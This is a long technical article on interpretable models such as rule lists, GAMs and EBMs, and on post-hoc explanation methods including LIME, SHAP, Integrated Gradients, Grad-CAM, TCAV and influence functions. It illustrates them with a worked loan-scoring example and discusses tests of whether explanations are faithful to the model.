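The result is limited evidence about the accuracy trade-off because, as Rudin notes, COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire added no accuracy, which matters to a court but doesn't test whether complexity improves accuracy. The rule lists were also trained on defendants from the same county as those they were tested on, which gave them an advantage. The comparison with random forests, support vector machines and several other algorithms is more relevant, and none of these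 beat the rule lists by a statistically significant margin on these records. But every method was wrong about a third of the time. Age, sex and criminal history may not contain much more information about the future, in which case a more complex model couldn't predict much better from them.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Rudin's proposed rule applies when accuracy is equal. The pneumonia team of the 1990s went further and chose a readable model that was less accurate. They wanted to predict each patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data had produced the rule in Lipton's example, that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

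In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the rule probably described a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and reach care sooner, and they receive more aggressive treatment, usually in intensive care. The hospital needed to know which patients would be in danger without that care, but the records showed who had died after receiving it.

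The team could have fixed how the network handled asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and there would have been no readable rule in which to spot the error. The team chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. They never confirmed that the network had learned the asthma pattern, but they had good reason to think it had, because a less accurate program had found the pattern in the same data.

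### How a generalised additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and used a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up one curve per feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, in this case the probability of death. The function g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds for a yes-or-no outcome. β₀ is a starting score, and each f is the curve for one feature. To score a patient, the model adds the height of each curve at that patient's values to β₀. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those aged 85 and above. That difference of 0.6 in log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8 if everything else is equal.

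Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves can represent patterns that a single weight cannot, such as a risk that is high for both very slow and very fast heart rates. A plain GAM cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature, so Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of features, which can each be drawn as a heat map. Their model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a reader had 56 graphs to inspect, 46 for single features and ten for pairs.

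The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a modern version of this model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns the curves. For each feature in turn, the program fits a small decision tree that uses only that feature to predict the remaining errors, then adds the result to the feature's curve. It cycles through the features many times, repeats the whole process on different samples of the data, and averages the curves. Training may therefore use thousands of trees, as a black-box ensemble does, but all the trees for one feature add up to a single curve. The graphs of these curves show the calculation itself, so people don't need a separate explanation of what the model computes.

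On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs reproduced the asthma pattern. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later mentioned heart disease. The rule-learning program of the 1990s had not found the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, so a team that repaired only the asthma rule would have missed them. Doctors could set these curves to zero or redraw them, but Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting costs would want to keep the patterns because they correctly predict deaths under existing care.

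### Recent accuracy comparisons

The usual alternative to an EBM on tabular data is boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects errors in the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular programs for building them. The table gives AUC figures for five datasets, including a second medical task from the 2015 paper. Liyanage and Thayasivam took their figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that includes the EBM, so their figures are not independent.

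| Data | Source | Additive model | Boosting | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | Caruana and colleagues | 0.8576 | 0.8493 | 0.8460 | 0.8432 |
| Hospital readmission | Caruana and colleagues | 0.7833 | 0.7835 | 0.7671 | 0.7523 |
| Income above $50,000 | Liyanage and Thayasivam | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Heart disease | Liyanage and Thayasivam | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
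| Card fraud | Liyanage and Thayasivam | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

Larger comparisons give similar results. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had a mean AUC of 0.9188 over 40 datasets, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. But 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the EBM's lead was larger on those. Subtracting their results suggests that LightGBM led by about 0.001 on the 24 real datasets, a negligible difference in practice.

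Neural networks also scored about the same as the EBM, at least on a survey-based heart-disease task in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). The EBM scored 0.8430, a conventional neural network 0.8432 and CatBoost 0.8439. TabICL, a large network pretrained to make predictions from tables, scored 0.8440 but took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

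Some researchers have tried to make neural networks themselves readable. The additive network in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) performed about as well as its black-box counterpart. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a readable network that matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three.

The evidence is less favourable to very short models. In the 40-dataset comparison, the two more compact models that the paper proposed scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points below the leaders. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, though by a limited margin. Compact models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce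 sparse models took significantly longer. On tabular data, then, giving up the black box usually loses little accuracy, but a model short enough to memorise may lose more than one that takes 56 graphs to show.

### Models that organisations buy

Many organisations cannot choose the form of their model because they buy it from a supplier. Rudin regards this as the hardest obstacle to her proposal. A company can charge for COMPAS, but probably not for three rules that anyone can copy. She sees no solution except through policy, such as paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

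Suppliers may also argue that secrecy prevents people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score becomes a better borrower. This argument works for debts and late payments, but less well for features that only correlate with the outcome and that applicants can change without becoming more creditworthy.

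*Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* argues that past spending on black boxes and the difficulty of building interpretable models also encourage companies to market post-hoc explanations instead. For a hospital that has already bought a black-box system, these explanations may be the only option, even if there were good alternatives at the start.

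### How a readable model can mislead

People can read a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The asthma curve accurately shows what the model computes, but a doctor who took it for a medical fact would endanger patients. The same model's heart rate graph makes no sense unless the reader knows that 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero because the database used zero for normal or unmeasured rates.

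Even a short rule list can give a misleading reason for a prediction. Suppose a 19-year-old man has five prior offences. The first rule in the list above applies to him, so the apparent reason is that he is young and male. Yet the list would make the same prediction if he were 40, because he has more than three prior offences. *No silver bullet* argues more generally that the reasons people read off decision trees and rule lists can contain many unnecessary conditions. It recommends computing a minimal set of sufficient reasons instead, which a program can do efficiently for both kinds of model. Interpretable models may therefore need explanations too, although these can be exact.

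### Images, language and the dispute in 2026

Images are harder to handle because a single pixel has no useful meaning. Rudin's answer is a network with an extra layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network selects as typical of a class. To classify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with prototypes such as the head and throat of a clay-colored sparrow, then adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. A user can read the final sum and see which parts the network matched, but not what made them similar, because a deep network still computes the similarities.

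Other researchers think that insisting on readable models could do harm where black boxes work better. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that many real problems have no adequate interpretable model, and cites an argument that doctors must use the technology that gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. That argument is sound if researchers have measured patient outcomes. The pneumonia network had the best test score, but using it to decide whom to admit might have led to more deaths.

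For language models, the two sides now largely agree. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism but says that her advice dates from a time when developers could still choose an interpretable model, whereas "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Rudin co-wrote the 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which favours interpretable models where they are feasible. The paper acknowledges that language models and other foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) have no known interpretable form, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. The two sides still disagree mainly about using black boxes on tabular data, where the accuracy figures support Rudin's position, and about how much a readable model helps its users.

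Leonelli proposes a compromise for decisions based on text, such as whether to grant a claim for welfare benefits. A language model would extract facts like income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then use those facts to work out whether the person is eligible. Experts would specify the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge any link in it. Leonelli illustrates the design with a scenario, but it has not been tested. The language model's reading of the documents would still be opaque, and Leonelli lists translating text into variables as one of the unsolved problems.

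## How the main explanation methods work

Post-hoc methods explain models that people can't read directly, and they differ in what they need access to. Some only send inputs to the model and record its outputs. Others use its parameters to calculate how the output responds to small changes, and influence functions also need the training data. A hospital that has bought a supplier's system can often send it inputs but not inspect its parameters, which limits it to the first kind.

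Most of these methods produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in one output. A small, made-up loan model shows how they can arrive at different numbers. It has three yes-or-no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (A), no missed payments (B) and long residence at one address (C). The approval score is

f = 0.10 + 0.30A + 0.20B + 0.30AB

The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.30 only if an applicant has both a steady income and no missed payments. Residence has no effect. An applicant with all three features, written (1,1,1), scores 0.90, and one with none scores 0.10. The model is simple enough to read directly, so explanations of it are easy to check. The 0.30 is hard to divide between income and payment history because neither produces it alone.

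### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any kind of model. LIME's surrogate only has to match the model near a single input, where even a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum. The method takes five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of ones and zeros that people can understand. For a text, each entry shows whether a word is present. For a photograph, each entry stands for a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.
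2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching random entries from one to zero, which deletes a word or greys out a patch.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the original.
5. Choose at most K features and fit a weighted sum of them to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most.

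LIME produces a short list of features, with positive numbers for those that raised the score and negative numbers for those that lowered it. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a photograph that included an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

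L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations with up to K features and to infinity for those with more, so it acts as a strict limit on the number of features.

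The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so a program can try each of them once. Suppose it sets σ so that each changed answer divides a copy's weight by four. For applicant (1,1,1), the best surrogate is then g = −0.092 + 0.54A + 0.44B, which assigns 0.54 to steady income, 0.44 to no missed payments and 0 to residence. These two coefficients fall to 0.45 and 0.35 if all eight cases count equally, and approach 0.60 and 0.50 if nearly all the weight is on cases close to the applicant. Only σ changes between these results, and neither the model nor the applicant determines which σ is right.

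The time needed to explain a prediction depends mainly on how fast the black box runs. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a single prediction by the Inception network took about ten minutes.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes two weaknesses of LIME. First, the ones and zeros that record which image patches are present may not express what matters. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no patch is responsible, because the colour is everywhere. Second, if the black box's output curves sharply even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it well. A user can at least detect the second problem by measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies.

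*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's sampling and fitting involve uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to randomness because distant copies get little weight, but weighting doesn't remove this uncertainty. A small σ can even add to it by leaving only a few copies with much influence on the result.

To give users a view of the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing them a small set of explained examples. Their program adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the coverage of important features. This shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

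### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players in game theory. When the method is used to explain a prediction, the features are the players and the model's score is the proceeds. A program starts from a baseline, the reference input against which it measures contributions, and switches the features one at a time to their values in the case being explained. Each feature gets credit for the change it causes in the score. Because that credit depends on the order of the switches, the program averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

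For applicant (1,1,1) and baseline (0,0,0), the order matters only for A and B:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B before A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Residence adds nothing in any order, so the Shapley values are 0.45, 0.35 and 0. They add up to 0.80, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.90 and the baseline's 0.10. Averaging splits the interaction of 0.30 equally between the two features that produce it.

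The general formula for feature i among M features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already in place.

Other researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a starting value plus one number per feature. Then they proved that only Shapley values give such an explanation three properties:

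- *Local accuracy:* the starting value and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output.
- *Missingness:* a feature that is absent gets zero.
- *Consistency:* if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

LIME with the usual weights breaks at least one of these. In the loan example, the surrogate's numbers add up to 0.888 instead of 0.90.

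The proof is good mathematical support for Shapley values, but it depends on an agreed definition of the model's output when a feature is absent. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so someone has to choose a substitute, and the theorem doesn't determine which one to use.

Some evidence also suggests that people find the division natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 crowd workers a decision tree for disease risk. The average risk was 20, and it rose to 80 for a person with both fever and cough. When asked to divide the 60-point increase between the symptoms, the workers most often gave 30 to each, as Shapley values do. An older method by Saabas, which followed only the order of the tree's tests, would have given fever 20 and cough 40. The experiment supports equal division as a convention, but it didn't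 test whether the numbers help anyone predict or correct a model.

### Why the answer depends on the baseline

Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with baseline (1,0,0), a person who has a steady income but has missed payments and moved recently. That person scores 0.40. The applicant also has a steady income, so switching A to the applicant's value doesn't change the score, regardless of the order in which the features are switched. Switching B raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90. The Shapley values are now 0, 0.50 and 0.

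Steady income has the same role in the formula as before. The values changed because an attribution explains the difference between two outputs, and steady income can't explain a difference from somebody who also has it. Baseline (0,0,0) is right for asking why this applicant scored higher than a person with none of these advantages, and (1,0,0) is right for a comparison with other people in steady work. A lender can influence which feature seems responsible by choosing the baseline, so an attribution is incomplete without it.

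SHAP usually compares an applicant with a population rather than a single reference person. It starts from the model's average output, and when only some of the applicant's features are in place, it averages over possible values of the others. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income and half have no missed payments, independently of each other. The average score is 0.425, and applicant (1,1,1) gets about 0.26 for income, 0.21 for payments and 0 for residence. These add up to 0.475, the amount by which the applicant's score exceeds the average.

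The program also needs a rule for choosing those possible values. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common ones. The interventional version draws the values from the whole population, while the observational version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features already in place.

The choice between the interventional and observational versions matters when features are correlated. If the people with long residence are exactly those with a steady income, the interventional values stay at 0.26 for income, 0.21 for payments and 0 for residence. In the observational version, long residence implies a steady income, so the values become 0.125, 0.225 and 0.125. Residence gets as much credit as income, even though the formula doesn't use residence.

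An auditor who wants to know what the model computes would therefore probably prefer the interventional version, but it has the disadvantage of running the model on combinations that never occur, such as a steady income with a short residence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspected that inputs very different from the training data could distort attributions, because the model hasn't been trained to handle them.

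### How SHAP programs reduce the cost

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features. With M features there are 2ᴹ sets, because each feature is either in or out, so 30 features need over a billion outputs and 100 need about 10³⁰. If the baseline is a population, each output is an average over many runs of the model.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, reduces this cost for any model. It uses the same kind of weighted fitting as LIME, but Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the result equal to the Shapley values:

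π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C × k × (M − k)]

Here k is the number of features present in the copy and C is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With ten features, a copy with only one feature present, or only one absent, has a weight of 0.1. A copy with five present has a weight of about 0.0014, 70 times less. Copies near the two extremes count most because they show what a feature does alone or what the model loses without it. The formula gives an infinite weight to the copies with all features present or all absent, so the program makes the surrogate match the model's outputs for those two copies exactly. KernelSHAP's attributions therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, while LIME's may not.

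Fitting the surrogate to every copy would still take 2ᴹ outputs. KernelSHAP saves time by using a sample of copies, each of which helps estimate all the attributions at once. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments, this gave more accurate estimates than earlier sampling methods with fewer runs of the model. But the estimates can vary each time KernelSHAP is run, and the usual version treats the features as independent.

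TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper, needs no sampling but works only for decision trees and ensembles of them. To find a tree's output when some features are absent, it follows the branch the input takes at each test of a present feature. At each test of an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. TreeSHAP avoids repeating this process for every set of features, as a direct calculation would.

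TreeSHAP handles all the sets of features in one pass through the tree. Only the few features tested on the way to an end point affect whether an applicant reaches it, so most differences between sets are irrelevant. The program only has to record what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each end point. For T trees with up to L end points and D levels of tests, the running time falls from about T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D², where M is the number of features. With 100 features and ten levels, the last factor drops from 2¹⁰⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction made by 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes a later algorithm that reduces D² to D without using more memory.

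TreeSHAP is fast enough to explain every row of a dataset, so analysts can average the size of each feature's attributions to measure its global importance. Lundberg and colleagues showed that two common measures of feature importance in trees, the number of tests that use a feature and the total error those tests remove, can fall when the feature's real effect on the output rises.

### Saliency maps

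A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so sampling sets of pixels is slow. Gradient methods are much faster, but they need access to the network's parameters. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per input, each showing how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. Training a neural network already involves computing slopes for its parameters by working backwards from the output, and the same procedure can compute a slope for every pixel in one pass.

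Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these slopes to make saliency maps. Near a given image I₀, they approximated the score for class c by a weighted sum of the pixels:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀

The brightness of each point on the map shows the size of the slope at that pixel. A colour image has three slopes per pixel, and the map uses the largest. The calculation is quick and needs no additional training.

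A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, which is different from how much each input contributed to the score. If the answers in the loan model could vary continuously, the gradient at (1,1,1) would be 0.60 for income, 0.50 for payments and 0 for residence. These add up to 1.10, which is more than the whole score.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that contributed to the output. In the one-input model f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient attributes nothing to x, even though increasing x from 0 to 1 raised the output from 0 to 1. An image classifier that already assigns "dog" a probability near 1 may behave the same way, because small changes in the evidence for a dog barely affect its output.

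### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this problem by adding up the slopes along the way from a baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, changes all the inputs together in a straight line from baseline x′ to input x. The attribution for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The integral is the average slope for that input along the line, and the bracket in front of it is the distance the input has moved. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so Integrated Gradients gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

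A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The exact attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so developers can compare the sum of the approximate attributions with that figure and use more points if it is too far off.

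For the loan model with baseline (0,0,0), Integrated Gradients gives the same values as Shapley, again treating the answers as continuous:

| Method | Steady income | No missed payments | Long residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.10 |
| LIME, weight divided by four per change | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Shapley, baseline (0,0,0) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,0,0) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.80 |
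| Shapley, baseline (1,0,0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues compared them on a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first value is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

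*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes Integrated Gradients as the only method that satisfies certain desirable axioms, but the original proof is narrower. It shows that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line, always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Shapley values average over many paths and also treat such inputs equally.

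Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline as much as Shapley values do. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel gets no credit, even if black markings identify the animal in the image.

### Grad-CAM

Maps of individual pixels can be hard to interpret, and some look almost the same whichever class they are supposed to explain. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses larger regions instead. It was designed for convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. Each convolutional layer produces feature maps, grids that show where a certain pattern occurs in the image. In the last of these layers, the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, and the grids still show roughly where they are.

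Grad-CAM first runs the image through the network. It then works backwards from the score y for the chosen class, but only as far as the last feature maps. For each map Aᵏ it averages the slopes over all Z cells of the grid, which gives the map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values replaced by zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heat map for "cat" covers the cat and the one for "dog" covers the dog. Producing a heat map takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, with no need to alter or retrain the network.

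The heat map's main weakness is its low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, which the program enlarges to fit the photograph. A user can see that the network responded to the cat but not why it chose "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied the heat map by a detailed pixel map, which brought out the stripes. The method also replaces negative values with zero, which hides evidence against the class.

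### What one explanation reveals about the model

Günther and colleagues asked how much people can learn about the rest of a model from a local explanation. They start with every function the model could be and keep those that give the observed output for one input. From these, they keep only the functions that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step makes the set less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

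By this standard, gradients are uninformative about a model known only to be smooth, because it could have the same slope at one point and behave in any way elsewhere. SHAP is similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative under stricter assumptions, such as shallow trees or limits on how sharply the function can bend. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

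Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances local explanations are meaningless. This seems too strong, because an explanation can rule out many functions without making the remaining set less complex, and it can still be exactly true of the case it explains. Such an explanation may satisfy an applicant who asks about one score, but an auditor who wants to predict how the model treats other people needs more.

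### TCAV: testing for concepts people can name

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a global method for neural networks. TCAV measures whether a concept that people can name, such as stripes, affects the scores for a whole class, such as zebras, so people don't have to look through hundreds of heat maps.

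The analyst collects images of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. In some of Kim and colleagues' experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that the units in a chosen layer produce. It then trains a simple linear classifier on the activations to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction that leads most directly from the classifier's "random" side to its "striped" side.

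The program then takes each zebra photograph and calculates whether moving its activations slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the list of activations for photograph x and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 would mean that a move towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of them.

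Any collection of images produces some vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and reject the concept if its average score is not significantly different from 0.5. With so many repetitions, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so analysts should also check how far the score is from 0.5. The concept's score counts only the direction of the effect, so a negligible increase in the zebra score counts as much as a large one.

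The result also depends on what the example images share. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEO photographs showed suits and ties. TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of, while later methods such as sparse autoencoders look for concepts automatically.

### Influence functions: tracing an output to training examples

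A lender may want to know which past loans led the model to reject an applicant. The direct method is to remove one loan from the training data, retrain the model, see how the prediction changes, and repeat for every loan. With 10,000 loans, that means training 10,000 models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics that estimates each loan's effect without retraining.

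The estimate starts from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For training example i and a prediction the analyst wants to explain, the influence score is

∇L(prediction)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example i)

The gradient on the right measures how each parameter affects the loss on the training example, and the gradient on the left measures how each parameter affects the loss on the prediction. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the slopes of the training loss change as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the gradient on the right into the distance the parameters would shift. The output is a ranked list of training examples. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example, and a negative score means it would be more confident.

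The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so even the network described earlier, with 13,301 parameters, would need about 177 million. Koh and Liang avoided building the full Hessian by computing only its product with particular lists of numbers, which takes far less time and memory.

The assumptions behind influence functions don't hold for neural networks, whose training loss has many valleys instead of one, but Koh and Liang found that the estimates can still be useful. The method is also designed for small changes. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out that removing a large group of examples can shift the parameters a long way, which makes the usual estimate inaccurate. They added a correction that also accounts for the curvature of the loss, and for linear models the estimates then agreed better with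 the true effects.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Feature attribution is still the most common choice in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 24 of them had used feature attribution. They named 16 techniques. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. The sample is small and may over-represent people who like explanations, but these answers fit the earlier success of LIME and SHAP as free tools.

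Günther and colleagues' list of the most prominent methods in 2025 includes SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For deep networks, *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) lists Integrated Gradients among the standard tools. It also mentions layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units in each layer.

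Researchers are also adapting the older procedures to new problems. Javanbakhat and colleagues studied a statistical test that uses a neural network to decide whether two groups of medical images differ. They replaced the class score in Grad-CAM's calculation with the test result, so the heat map shows where the groups differ. To find the most influential images, they removed each one and recalculated the result. This didn't require retraining the network, so they could do it exactly, without influence functions.

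Research interests have shifted more than practice has. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% dealt with concept-based methods (including sparse autoencoders), 18% with feature attribution and saliency maps, and only 2% with tracing outputs to training data.

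## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Explanation methods can give different numbers even for a loan model whose formula fits on one line. Anyone can check those numbers against the formula, but a real black box has no readable formula showing how each input contributed to an output, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the input, the training data or the model, and see whether the explanation fits what happens.

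Practitioners often rely on their own expectations instead. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 12 had used quantitative measures, and eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen of the 34 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge can lead people to reject a faithful one. If the pneumonia network did learn that asthma lowers the risk of death, a faithful explanation would show this, and a doctor might reject the explanation even though the fault was in the model.

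### Deleting the highest-ranked features

The deletion test is based on the assumption that removing the features a model relies on most should change its output most. A program replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value, runs the model again and records the output, then repeats this for each remaining feature in rank order. A faster fall in the output indicates a better ranking.

In the loan model, applicant (1,1,1) scores 0.90. Setting steady income to zero lowers the score to 0.30, setting the payment record to zero as well lowers it to 0.10, and then setting long residence to zero changes nothing. An explanation that ranked residence first would do badly on this deletion test. But the gradient, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all rank income first and payments second when the baseline is (0,0,0), so they get identical results even though their numbers differ. Because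 the test uses only the order of the features, it can't show which numbers are right.

The replacement value also matters. If the tester replaces an applicant's features with those of a person who has missed payments but also has a steady income, deleting the applicant's steady income has no effect, and an explanation that ranked it first looks wrong. The test therefore favours explanations whose baseline matches the tester's replacement values.

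Deleting part of a photograph produces an image unlike any in the training data. Covering a dog's face with a grey square removes evidence of a dog but also adds the square itself, and the model's output may fall for either reason. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced each region with a blurred copy of itself to keep the images more realistic. This reduces the problem, but the model still has to classify partly blurred photographs.

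### Retraining without them

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR) that avoids running a model on kinds of inputs it was never trained on. The tester removes the features ranked most important from the data and trains a new model on what remains. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed features were important.

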